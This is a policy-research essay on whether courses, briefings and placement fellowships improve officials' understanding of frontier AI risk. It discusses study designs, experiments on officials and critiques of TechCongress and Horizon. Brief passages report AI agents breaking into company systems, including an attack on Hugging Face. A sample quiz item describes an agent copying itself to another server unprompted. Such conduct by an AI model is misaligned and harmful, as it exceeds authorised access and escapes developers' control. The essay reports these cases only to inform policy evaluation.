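A CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides measured only their policy preferences. It found that 57 percent favored a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). An aide could give that answer because of frontier models, children's use of chatbots or a general dislike of federal power.

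British surveys have focused more on AI at work. The AI questions the Civil Service added to its staff survey in 2025 covered how much time AI saves and how much it will change people's jobs, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026). About 27 percent said AI saved them at least an hour a week.

| Evidence | People covered | What it measures | Measures change? |
|---|---|---|---|
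| *What Washington Says About AGI* | All members of Congress | Public statements | No |
| IST survey | 111 security practitioners and policymakers | Expectations and concern | No |
| Penta Group survey | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | AI use and sources of information | Yes, since 2025 |
| CNCT Capitol Pulse survey | House and Senate aides | Policy preference | No |
| Civil Service People Survey | British civil servants | Time saved, expected change to jobs | No, the questions were new |

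### Other reasons officials may have changed their minds

Even if officials understand frontier AI risk better than in 2023, courses are only one possible cause. Developers have released much more capable models since then. IST opened its survey just after Anthropic announced Mythos, which many House members had brought up at their April roundtable.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems. IST closed its survey just before the news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the people it surveyed were worried before they heard about the attack. If IST had asked them in September, it would probably have found more concern, whether or not they had received any training. People can also learn facts from such incidents. Anyone who followed the news that summer learned that an agent can go well beyond what its developers intended, but would have learned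 little about biological weapons.

Constituents also pressure lawmakers by writing to them. Their messages can make a lawmaker aware of the issue, and perhaps keen to be seen acting on it, without explaining how a model could get out of control.

Press coverage probably reached more officials than all the courses combined. In the weeks around the June 2025 hearing, Senator Chris Murphy, former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg and two founders of Axios published pieces about how profoundly AI would change society.

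These causes can also make a course look more effective than it is. For example, a group of staffers might average 40 out of 100 on a test in June 2026, take a course in August and average 60 on the same test in September. If similar staffers who didn't take the course went from 40 to 55 because of the news, the course added only five points. An organiser with no comparison group would credit the course with all 20.

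Comparing people who took a course with people who didn't would not solve this, because of selection effects. A staffer might sign up for a course because the Hugging Face attack alarmed them.

### A lottery for the boot camp

Stanford could avoid both problems with a lottery. Applications for the 2026 camp were due to open in April, four months before the event, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp*. HAI could select the qualified applicants, as it presumably does now, and give them all a short test. It could then assign the places by lottery and test everyone again three months after the camp. News about AI would reach both those who attended and those who didn't, so any difference between the two groups larger than chance would explain would come from the camp.

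HAI could keep its balance between the parties by holding separate draws for Democrats and Republicans, or it could hold separate draws for House and Senate staff. Applicants who weren't drawn could take a shorter online course after the second test. Civil servants in the British trial accepted a similar arrangement, although 58 percent of those who waited were satisfied with taking part, compared with 71 percent of those who got the course first. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) also used a waiting list to test a civil service course on another subject.

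The main difficulty is the small size of the camp. Suppose 28 people win places and 28 lose. Researchers usually set two standards for a study like this. If the camp has no effect, there should be only a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one (the significance level). If it does have an effect of a certain size, there should be an 80 percent chance of detecting it (the power). For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that meets both standards is about

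2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 percent level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 percent power. With 28 people in each group, the answer is about 0.75.

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are around the average. If it is 15 points on a test out of 100, 0.75 standard deviations is about 11 points. For a difference that large, the average participant would have to score higher than about 77 percent of the people who lost the draw. A three-day course might achieve that on a subject it taught thoroughly, but it would be a large effect.

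Combining four years of lotteries would give 112 people in each group and lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.37 standard deviations, or between five and six points. An effect of that size would place the average participant above about 64 percent of the comparison group. Quadrupling the sample only halves the detectable effect because precision improves with the square root of sample size.

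A single year's results could still be misleading. If the camp's true effect were 0.37 standard deviations, a study with 28 people in each group would detect it less than a third of the time, and HAI might wrongly conclude that the camp didn't work. A difference would have to be at least 0.52 standard deviations to count as significant, so a significant result would exaggerate the true effect.

The first test would help with this by letting researchers adjust for what each person already knew. If the correlation between people's first and second scores were 0.6, the detectable effect would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 for one year and from 0.37 to 0.30 for four. Dropouts would raise it. If only 73 percent took the second test, matching the response rate in the British trial, about 20 people would be left in each group and the one-year figure would rise to nearly 0.9. HAI should therefore keep in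 touch with staffers who change jobs. It should also count everyone who won a place as part of the camp group, including those who did not attend, so that it does not compare only the most committed winners with all of the losers.

HAI may not have 56 qualified applicants. With only 40, it could give places to 28 and compare them with the other 12, but it could then reliably detect only effects of almost a full standard deviation or larger.

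A four-year study that began in 2027 would not reach its last group until 2030, and by then the camp's agenda and the AI models would both have changed. Several programs could instead hold their own lotteries in the same year and use the same test. This would show whether such courses work on average, though not which of them works best.

### What to ask

The test should consist of questions with better and worse answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents one such test for the general public. But tests of general knowledge may miss what matters at work. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) suggests that widely used ones may not match the skills people need for real decisions, and recommends realistic scenarios from their own field. For a congressional staffer, these could look like this:

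| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| A developer says its model refused all 200 requests for help growing a dangerous virus. What does this tell you about what the model knows? | Very little. It shows that the safeguards worked on those requests. Testers would also have to switch the safeguards off, or try to get around them. |
| In a test, an AI agent copied itself to another server, though nobody had told it to. Should the developer look for the line of code responsible? | Probably not. Developers train models on data and don't write a rule for each behavior. The training and the task are better places to look. |
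| A bill would make developers state the exact probability that a new model will fail in an unforeseen way. What would you tell your boss? | Nobody has a reliable way to calculate this. The bill could require the results of specific tests instead. |
| What is the best argument that people will keep control of much more capable AI, and the best argument that they won't? | A fair account of both, with some evidence for each. |

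Some answers will go out of date. The answer about the bill matches the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which found no viable technical way to rigorously quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems. HAI would have to check each year whether this was still true.

The people marking the answers shouldn't know who went to the camp. HAI could also ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them and whether they support licences for developers. It should report these answers separately and not treat any of them as correct, because a staffer may leave less worried as a result of learning what the tests measure.

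The test should also include a few questions on subjects the camp covers at length, such as AI in hospitals. The 2026 camp had no session mainly about frontier AI risk, so its participants might well have done no better on questions about that risk than the people who stayed in Washington. If they improved on the hospital questions but not on the frontier risk questions, HAI would know that its teaching works but its agenda needs to change.

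## What do experiments on informing and training officials show?

Short talks and courses can change what officials decide. Brazilian mayors adopted a cheap tax policy after hearing one presentation about it, and American judges appear to have ruled differently after a two-week economics course. Neither the presentation nor the course was about AI. The American experiment closest to this subject measured only whether state legislators' offices clicked on links about AI and signed up for a webinar.

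### Emails about AI to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. According to The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

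Engagement was 34 percent higher among offices that got a story than in the comparison group, and 28 percent higher among those that got expert information. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories and expert information worked equally well. It made no difference whether the email presented AI as an economic or an ethical issue. Offices in more professional legislatures responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

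"Engagement" meant clicking a link, registering for a webinar or attending it. The percentages are relative, so if three in every 100 comparison offices had engaged (an invented figure), a 34 percent increase would mean about one more office per 100.

Clicks, registrations and attendance all fall short of the first of Kirkpatrick's levels. Someone who clicks on a fact sheet may close it ten seconds later, someone who registers for a webinar may not turn up, and someone who attends may learn nothing.

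Other email trials show that clicks can be a poor measure of what legislators learn or do. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four trials with fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and domestic violence. Engagement most often rose when researchers put the legislator's name or district in the subject line, or chose recipients by their committees. Adding a name doesn't teach the legislator anything about the subject, and engagement was not consistently linked to whether legislators mentioned the subject in public statements.

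Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages meant to increase state legislators' support for early childcare policies could reduce it. An advocacy group that tracked only clicks would have missed this effect.

### Beyond clicks

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* reports a trial in which state legislators who received research by email mentioned research and data more often in public. But they posted less often about the need for new evidence, perhaps because they thought enough already existed. It would be unfortunate if legislators concluded the same about frontier AI, where methods for testing dangerous capabilities are still immature.

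In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Max Crowley and colleagues tried closer contact than email by linking congressional offices with researchers. Members of his team have also worked on how to measure whether Congress uses research. At a conference in December 2020, Long, Green and colleagues presented a survey of 80 congressional staff and a method for coding the text of bills (*Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). Staff may exaggerate their use of research in a survey. Research use is harder to fake in a bill, but a sponsor can cite a study to support a decision made before anyone read it.

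Analyses of bill text can also miss real effects. Policymakers use research more often as a source of ideas than to settle a particular decision, according to slides on state AI policy (Rutgers, 2026). A course might improve how a staffer thinks about AI without leading them to write anything a researcher could trace back to it.

Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings changed legislators' positions on real bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave about 75 legislators in a Southern state four each, picked at random. He could then compare each legislator's positions on bills with and without a briefing. In total he had some 1,200 combinations of legislator and bill, about 300 of them with a briefing. The Niskanen Center introduced his findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

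Stanford's HAI could use this design for its boot camp. It could randomly assign half the participants to a session on testing frontier models and the other half to one on AI in hospitals, then test everyone on both subjects. The groups would be small, but no one would have to miss the boot camp to serve as a comparison.

### Brazilian mayors and a letter to taxpayers

Few experiments track whether information given to officials leads to a policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did so in *How Research Affects Policy*, working with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They invited mayors attending a national convention to a session on research about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Officials who came heard a presentation and took home a printed summary.

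Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes the same result as a 33 percent increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the session. These figures imply that about 40 percent of attending municipalities used the letters and that about 30 percent would have done so without the session.

Conditions for adoption were close to ideal. The letters are cheap, a mayor can order them, and the research showed that they work. The presentation covered only one policy, and officials had a printed summary, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Even so, about 60 percent of the municipalities whose officials attended weren't using the letters when the researchers checked.

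In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The mayors valued large studies more than small ones but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although a policy that works in one may fail in the other.

### How officials weigh evidence

Officials also tend to overlook how uncertain a result is. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) describes experiments with policymakers, development practitioners and researchers, run through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants said what effects they expected from development programs, then saw evaluation results, and the experiments measured how much their beliefs changed. Before seeing any results, policymakers were more optimistic and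 more certain than the other groups, despite knowing less about the programs.

Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise an estimate is. Suppose two programs each raise school enrolment by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the range is 4 to 6 points for one and −5 to 15 for the other. An official who looks only at the estimates will rate the two programs equally, although the second may well do nothing or reduce enrolment.

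Inés, the imaginary lawyer at the EU's AI Office, faced the same problem with a developer's report of 40 failed cyberattacks. If regulators read safety reports the way Vivalt and Coville's participants read evaluations, many would look no further than "zero out of 40".

Officials may also choose a program with a smaller effect if someone they trust recommends it. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programs. The policymakers accepted a 5.0 percentage point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended the program. The sample was 156 policy professionals from five workshops, according to World Bank slides.

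This may be reasonable, since a local expert can know that a district has no teachers to staff a new school. But AI experts disagree about the size of the risk and what to do about it, so an official's conclusions may depend largely on which experts she meets.

Officials don't necessarily favor better research methods. Nakajima (2021) found that US state and local education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational research, which is more open to selection effects.

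### Teaching Pakistani officials to judge evidence

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) report in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* that a course can teach this distinction. They ran a trial with about 200 people entering Pakistan's senior civil service, whom they call deputy ministers. In late 2020, a lottery gave each participant either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data, or *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as a placebo. Participants had first said which book they wanted, and the researchers accounted for this choice because it affected the lottery odds.

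Each official had to write a 1,500-word summary of the book and an essay of the same length on how to apply it at work. The essays were graded, and the best won shopping vouchers worth up to $150. In March 2021, each group met online for presentations, a lecture by an author of the group's book, and a discussion. The workshop counted for 5 percent of the requirements for graduating from the training academy.

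Officials trained in econometrics later scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group on the academy's research methods and public policy assessments. The average trained official would score higher than about 69 percent of the placebo group at the low end of that range and about 79 percent at the high end. The academy ran these assessments for its own purposes, so the scores are more convincing evidence than answers to the researchers' questions.

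In May, Mehmood and colleagues asked participants to choose between computer labs and a deworming program for schools in the town of Kuchlak. They then described a randomised study in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13 percent 20 years later, and asked participants to choose again. Support for deworming among the trained officials rose from 40 to 80 percent, even though the researchers had recommended the computer labs. The placebo group did not become more supportive of deworming, and some of its members changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

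The officials were answering a survey question, and their answers did not bring either program to Kuchlak's schools. The description also gave no confidence intervals and mentioned only one study. An official who had fully absorbed the course might have asked how precise the 13 percent was and whether other studies had found similar results. The doubling of support for deworming shows that trained officials responded to a randomised trial, but it does not show that they examined the trial critically.

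The draft's abstract says that officials rated quantitative analysis 50 percent more important "after six months", but according to its timetable they gave those ratings at the end of the March session, right after discussing the subject. Just before that session, four months after the lottery, the difference was about 35 percent. The draft also reports "essentially no attrition" in one place and roughly 10 percent in another. The trial's entry in a public registry, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer's *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2022), dates from more than a year after the draft, so it can't show that the researchers chose their outcomes in advance.

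In *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024), the same three researchers, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, randomly assigned senior Pakistani bureaucrats to workshops about AI. The training affected the bureaucrats' willingness to adopt AI and how much funding they allocated to digitization. Citizens also rated trained officials more highly, particularly for their handling of land disputes.

Some officials were also randomly assigned to material on "AI fairness activism", which reduced the funding, the ratings and their willingness to adopt AI. None of these outcomes measures understanding of frontier AI risk. But the trial suggests that what the teacher emphasises can make officials more or less enthusiastic about AI, which is a good reason not to use enthusiasm or alarm as a measure of learning.

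### An economics course for judges

The longest-running course in this research is the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. Henry Manne, a leader of the movement to apply economics to law, founded it in 1976. Judges spent two weeks studying economics at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid, and could bring their families. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

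In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied how these judges' decisions changed after the course. A version of the paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. Judges were not randomly assigned to the course, so the researchers had to separate its effect from existing differences between judges who attended and those who didn't.

The main analysis compares judges who attended the course in different years. It leaves out judges who never attended because they already differed from the attendees before the course, and the two groups' decisions were moving in different directions.

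Suppose Judge Adams attends in 1980 and Judge Baker, from the same court, in 1984. Between 1979 and 1982, Adams goes from voting against federal agencies in 40 percent of cases to 60 percent, while Baker goes from 45 to 50 percent. If the agencies were bringing weaker cases by 1982, that would affect both judges. The researchers would therefore subtract Baker's change from Adams's and credit the course with 15 percentage points: (60 − 40) − (50 − 45). These numbers are invented, but the real analysis does the same thing for many judges at once, using this equation:

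decision = judge's usual tendency + court's average that year + γ × attended + other factors

"Attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, and γ (gamma) is the course's effect. The first term removes lasting differences between judges, such as how conservative they are. The second removes the effects of anything that influences a whole court in a given year. Courts largely assign cases to judges at random, so judges on the same court should get a similar mix of cases.

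Judges might still have signed up just as their views were changing, but the course's admission rules reduced this risk. Organisers took judges in order of application, and the course was full for most of its first decade, so some had to wait for a later session. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were slightly more likely to attend, but the appointing party did not predict which year they went. Older judges tended to go earlier.

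Ash and colleagues found three main changes:

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals court opinions | About 0.3 standard deviations in the short run | Fades, and disappears if judges who never attended are included |
| Appeals court votes against labor and environmental agencies | 16–17 percentage points more often | Votes were already shifting before the course |
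| Prison sentences in trial courts | 6 percentage points more often | The researchers could not rule out an earlier trend |

The early shift in votes on agencies is a serious problem, because judges who were already turning against regulation may have signed up for that reason. The early shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, for example when the researchers allow for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended. But the effect on these votes, unlike the prison result, also disappears when each case counts equally, rather than each year of a judge's decisions.

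It is also hard to say exactly what caused the changes. The organisers kept mailing material to judges and inviting them to other events, and some judges took advanced courses. Judges may also have met conservative law professors who later helped them find clerks. Any effect attributed to the course therefore includes the effects of both the two weeks of teaching and everything that followed from it.

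### What did the judges learn?

On average, judges who attended picked up economic concepts but not the tools for checking an economic claim. They used no more statistical language in their opinions than before, and perhaps less, although Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Officials could likewise leave an AI course talking fluently about "alignment" but no better at reading a safety test.

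The judges also applied what they learned to criminal cases, though criminal law wasn't a major part of the course. They sent more people to prison, with an increase of 8 percentage points for non-drug crimes and 4 points, which was not statistically significant, for drug crimes. Milton Friedman, who taught on the course, favored legalising recreational drugs, and Ash and colleagues think such views explain the difference.

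Famous liberal economists, including Paul Samuelson, also taught on Manne's course. George Priest, who taught on it regularly, recalled that Manne had them teach only subjects where their politics hardly mattered: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Counting speakers from each side is therefore a poor test of balance, and it matters more who teaches the disputed subjects.

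Ash and colleagues also estimated how much the course contributed to the conservative shift in the appeals courts. From the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, the probability of a conservative vote rose by about 20 percentage points. Their lowest estimate is that the course raised this probability by 5 points among the judges who attended. Because 40 percent of judges attended, they attribute 2 of the 20 points, or a tenth of the shift, to the course. But their estimates for votes in economic cases go as high as 30 points, and Mehmood and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the research, put the course's share of the shift at up to 30 percent. The course probably mattered, but its effect on American law as a whole is very uncertain.

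Regulators may respond to training in a similar way. Ash and colleagues cite Azgad-Tromer and Talley, who found that utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course.

### When does information change decisions?

The table compares four of the studies on three conditions that might explain their results, and on how long the effects lasted.

| Study | Length | Specific action | Officials' authority | How long the effect lasted |
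|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | One email | Click or sign up | Any office could do it | Only engagement measured |
| Hjort and colleagues | One session | Send reminder letters | Mayors could order them | Present after 15–24 months |
| Mehmood and colleagues, econometrics | Four months of part-time work | Look for causal evidence | Little yet, as they were new | Present after about 6 months |
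| Ash and colleagues | Two weeks | None | Judges decided cases | Language: about 3 years; prison: about 2 |

The mayors' session was far shorter than the judges' course, but its effect was still there more than a year later, so a program's length alone doesn't explain much. Once a town has set up a system for sending letters, the system can keep running even if the mayor forgets the presentation, while a judge has to apply economics again in each new case.

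When training aims to prompt a particular action, a specific request seems to help. *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an experiment that taught junior Pakistani officials the usefulness of empathy. Blood donations doubled, but only when blood banks asked officials for their exact blood type, which told them that their own donation would help.

The judges are an exception, because nobody told them to rule against a particular agency. But unlike most officials, they had a steady supply of decisions to make. Appeals judges vote in panels of three and trial judges sentence alone, so a new way of thinking could affect a case the following week. Teaching that way of thinking also took two weeks, and the short email or talk that worked for a simple action would probably not have been enough.

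These comparisons are only suggestive because the studies differ in country, subject and method as well as in the three conditions. A researcher could test specificity directly by giving two groups of officials the same talk but recommending an action at the end to only one group.

### What carries over to AI?

Teaching officials to judge evidence is the most promising use of these results. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone and someone who thinks it is a fantasy can agree that 40 failed attempts are weak evidence about a rare success. The Pakistani trial suggests that officials can learn this kind of reasoning and still use it months later. But the officials in that trial wrote graded essays, and the result counted towards their careers. A congressional staffer who listens to panels for three days does much less work and would probably learn less.

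Judging evidence is also harder to teach for AI. Economists broadly agree that a well-run randomised trial is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, but people who test frontier models have no equally settled standard for deciding that a model is safe. Instructors can therefore teach officials to spot a bad test but have no rule to give them for deciding when a test is sufficient.

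The reminder letters that the Brazilian mayors heard about have some rough equivalents in AI. For example, a purchasing official could require every bidder to state how many times it ran each safety test and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. This requirement would cost little, the official may be able to add it without asking Congress, and an instructor could hand out the exact wording. A single session might well persuade some officials to adopt it. But researchers had already shown that the letters worked when the mayors heard about them, and it would be much harder to show that a disclosure requirement prevents a rare disaster.

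No such shortcut exists for the largest questions, such as whether frontier developers should need a licence. Malo Bourgon and Hodan Omaar gave the Senate very different answers in 2023, and a course can't settle their disagreement by teaching one answer as fact. The judges' course suggests that teaching could still move officials' decisions on such questions, probably towards the teacher's own views. A campaigner might reasonably count that as success, but a university that wants officials to think for themselves should worry about it and have teachers who disagree with each other cover the disputed topics.

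Staffers also have far less power than judges. If a course changed the advice of 16 percent of the staffers who took it, which is about the size of the shift in judges' votes on labor and environmental agencies, about four in a class of 24 would advise their bosses differently on a frontier AI bill. Their bosses could ignore them. A staffer may also see only one serious frontier AI bill before changing jobs, whereas judges make such decisions many times a year.

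This makes timing more important for Congress than it was for the courts. A session on how to read safety tests would probably do more good a few weeks before a committee amends a bill than during a quiet August, because staffers could use what they learned before they forgot it or left their jobs. The session would have to reach the aides who work on that bill, and the speakers would need to stay available for questions while the committee negotiates the text.

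## How does training compare with placing new people in government?

A placement fellowship gives one office a full-time specialist for about a year, while a boot camp gives staff from many offices a few days of teaching. The fellow puts in far more hours but costs far more per person, and most fellows leave Congress when their term ends. The best-known American placement programs are TechCongress, which placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, and the Horizon Fellowship, which planned to place 35 people that year in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Congress could also hire permanent experts, as it did until the 1990s.

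### One fellow's year in the Senate

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, began a TechCongress fellowship in January 2025. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded the nonprofit because he was "increasingly underwater" on technology questions, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, Moore said TechCongress typically gets 200 to 300 applications per cycle. With 15 places, it would accept one applicant in 13 to 20. The Horizon Fellowship chooses fellows through written questions, interviews and paid work tests, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

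The Senate did not have to pay Nickelson, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists 2026 stipends of $96,720 a year for mid-career fellows and $6,125 a month for early-career fellows, who serve for ten months. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it funds its fellows for one or two years and pays them $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience.

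Fellows then have to find an office that will take them. The 2026 TechCongress group spent three weeks learning how Congress works, including how to write a memo and plan a hearing, before meeting interested staffers at an event on Capitol Hill (TechCongress, 2026). They interviewed with offices in February and March. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Cook calls this stage "challenging". He pitched himself as someone who wanted to reform the patent office with blockchain technology, and Representative Darrell Issa's office eventually made him an offer.

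In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson recalls joining the team that handled Senator Ben Ray Luján's work on the Commerce Committee. The team spent two to five days preparing a briefing memo for each hearing or bill-drafting session the senator planned to attend. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met interest groups, and wrote questions to fit his five minutes. Nickelson also worked on legislation, including the TEST AI Act, and asked lobbyists technical questions that exposed weak proposals.

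One of her jobs was to explain why companies spend millions protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This is directly relevant to frontier AI risk because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But other news often took up her day, such as the theft of $400,000 worth of lobsters, or a flood in New Mexico that had her rewriting hearing questions while she brushed her teeth.

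Nickelson left after a year. Five other fellows from 2025 took permanent jobs in Congress, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of them, Rahul Hebbar, stayed at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where he had worked on export controls as a fellow.

### How many fellows stay?

By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them (27 percent) had become full-time congressional staffers. TechCongress also tells job seekers that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, which is a much broader category than congressional staff.

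Horizon's figure is higher but counts even more kinds of work. Over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Policy roles include jobs at think tanks. In an earlier call for applicants, the Horizon Institute for Public Service gave a figure of 100 percent, which also counted people who went on to graduate study. Neither figure measures how many fellows are still advising officials three years later.

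Selection effects are a problem here too. Someone willing to move to Washington for a year probably wanted to work in policy already, and some fellows would have found a government job without help. Horizon could check this by following the careers of finalists it narrowly turned down. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of the program by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, says it is too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers.

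Fellows take time to become useful, so it matters how long they stay. Moore initially wanted technologists to work on some hard problems and then return to industry. He changed his mind after the first few groups, as he explained in Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of his funders. He estimated that a fellow who produces one unit of useful work in the first year would produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. One person staying four years would therefore produce 40 units, compared with four units from four people staying one year each.

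Moore was describing an impression, and nobody's output triples every year for long. But even if output only doubled after the first year and then stayed level, one person who stayed four years would produce seven units, while four people who each stayed one year would produce four in total.

### What do offices get from a fellow?

David Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned. He found that seven fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies and six on hearings, but only two on bills. Both groups valued the fellows' help in meetings with lobbyists, because the fellows could tell when a technical claim was false. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required.

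This is better evidence of changed behavior than any of the congressional courses has published, because it describes specific things people did at work. It is weaker evidence that fellows made a difference, since another staffer might have written the same letters. Shorr also didn't set out to judge performance, and he assumed the program's placements and reputation showed that it had succeeded.

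Moore's evidence for a larger effect is less convincing. He pointed out that members questioned OpenAI's chief executive more thoughtfully in 2023 than Facebook's in 2018. He also said the Senate Judiciary Committee held four technology hearings in the two years before the Facebook hearing, and had already held 11 in the Congress that began in 2023. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and committees would have held more hearings about AI even without TechCongress.

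Fellows also vary in how much they know. Charlie Mlcek, an economics graduate who joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow, was the first person to win the congressional fellowship directly from undergraduate study, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*. He had studied advanced AI for his final project and interned in a House office. A fellow like him may be very useful to the committee, but he lacks the experience of someone who has tested frontier models.

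Technical depth may not matter most. One of the fellows Shorr interviewed credited his success to being "an activist more than a technologist", because he could break a problem into parts that Congress could act on. Another worried about sounding confident on subjects outside his specialty. An office with only one technologist may easily treat a roboticist as an authority on biological weapons.

### Who pays, and what do critics say?

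Horizon has attracted more criticism than TechCongress, mainly because of its first funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who ran the AI forums with Chuck Schumer.

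The critics accused the fellows of pushing Congress towards speculative dangers. Deborah Raji, who later taught at Stanford's boot camp, told Politico that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from biased systems, misinformation and privacy. The critics also objected to financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Raji argued that licences for frontier developers would protect such companies from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest".

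Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave the foundation no shares in the company. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to charity, and Heinrich's office said the senator decided his own policies.

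There is more evidence for the concern about ideas than for the one about profit. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By 2023, Horizon's page no longer contained the sentence about shared interests. The first fellows may therefore have been more worried about catastrophe than a random group of AI experts. Their colleagues should know about that possibility, though it wouldn't make the fellows' advice wrong.

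Conservatives later raised similar objections. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy advanced chips before foreign ones. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many national security specialists also favored limits on chip exports, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the fellow influenced it. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about export controls and that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

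Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, but it has relied heavily on a few donors. Grantable's summary of tax filings, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists an $11.8 million grant in 2023 from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation. That grant was nearly 40 percent of the $30.1 million Horizon received from 2022 to 2024.

TechCongress also refuses corporate money and says no funder provides more than a fifth of its budget. It promises to serve both parties equally, and its placements are close to even. Its *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists eight fellows with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee. The two programs aren't entirely separate, because Horizon has given TechCongress about $240,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

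Courses also have biased funders and speakers, but a boot camp speaker gets only an hour with people who work for someone else, while a fellow can spend a year helping to write questions, letters and bills. In 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A fellow with that background may know better than anyone in the Senate how a developer tests its models, but may also sympathise with former colleagues. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on licensing. Publishing each fellow's funder, previous employer and assigned bills would let outsiders judge whether there is a conflict of interest.

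### Comparing the two

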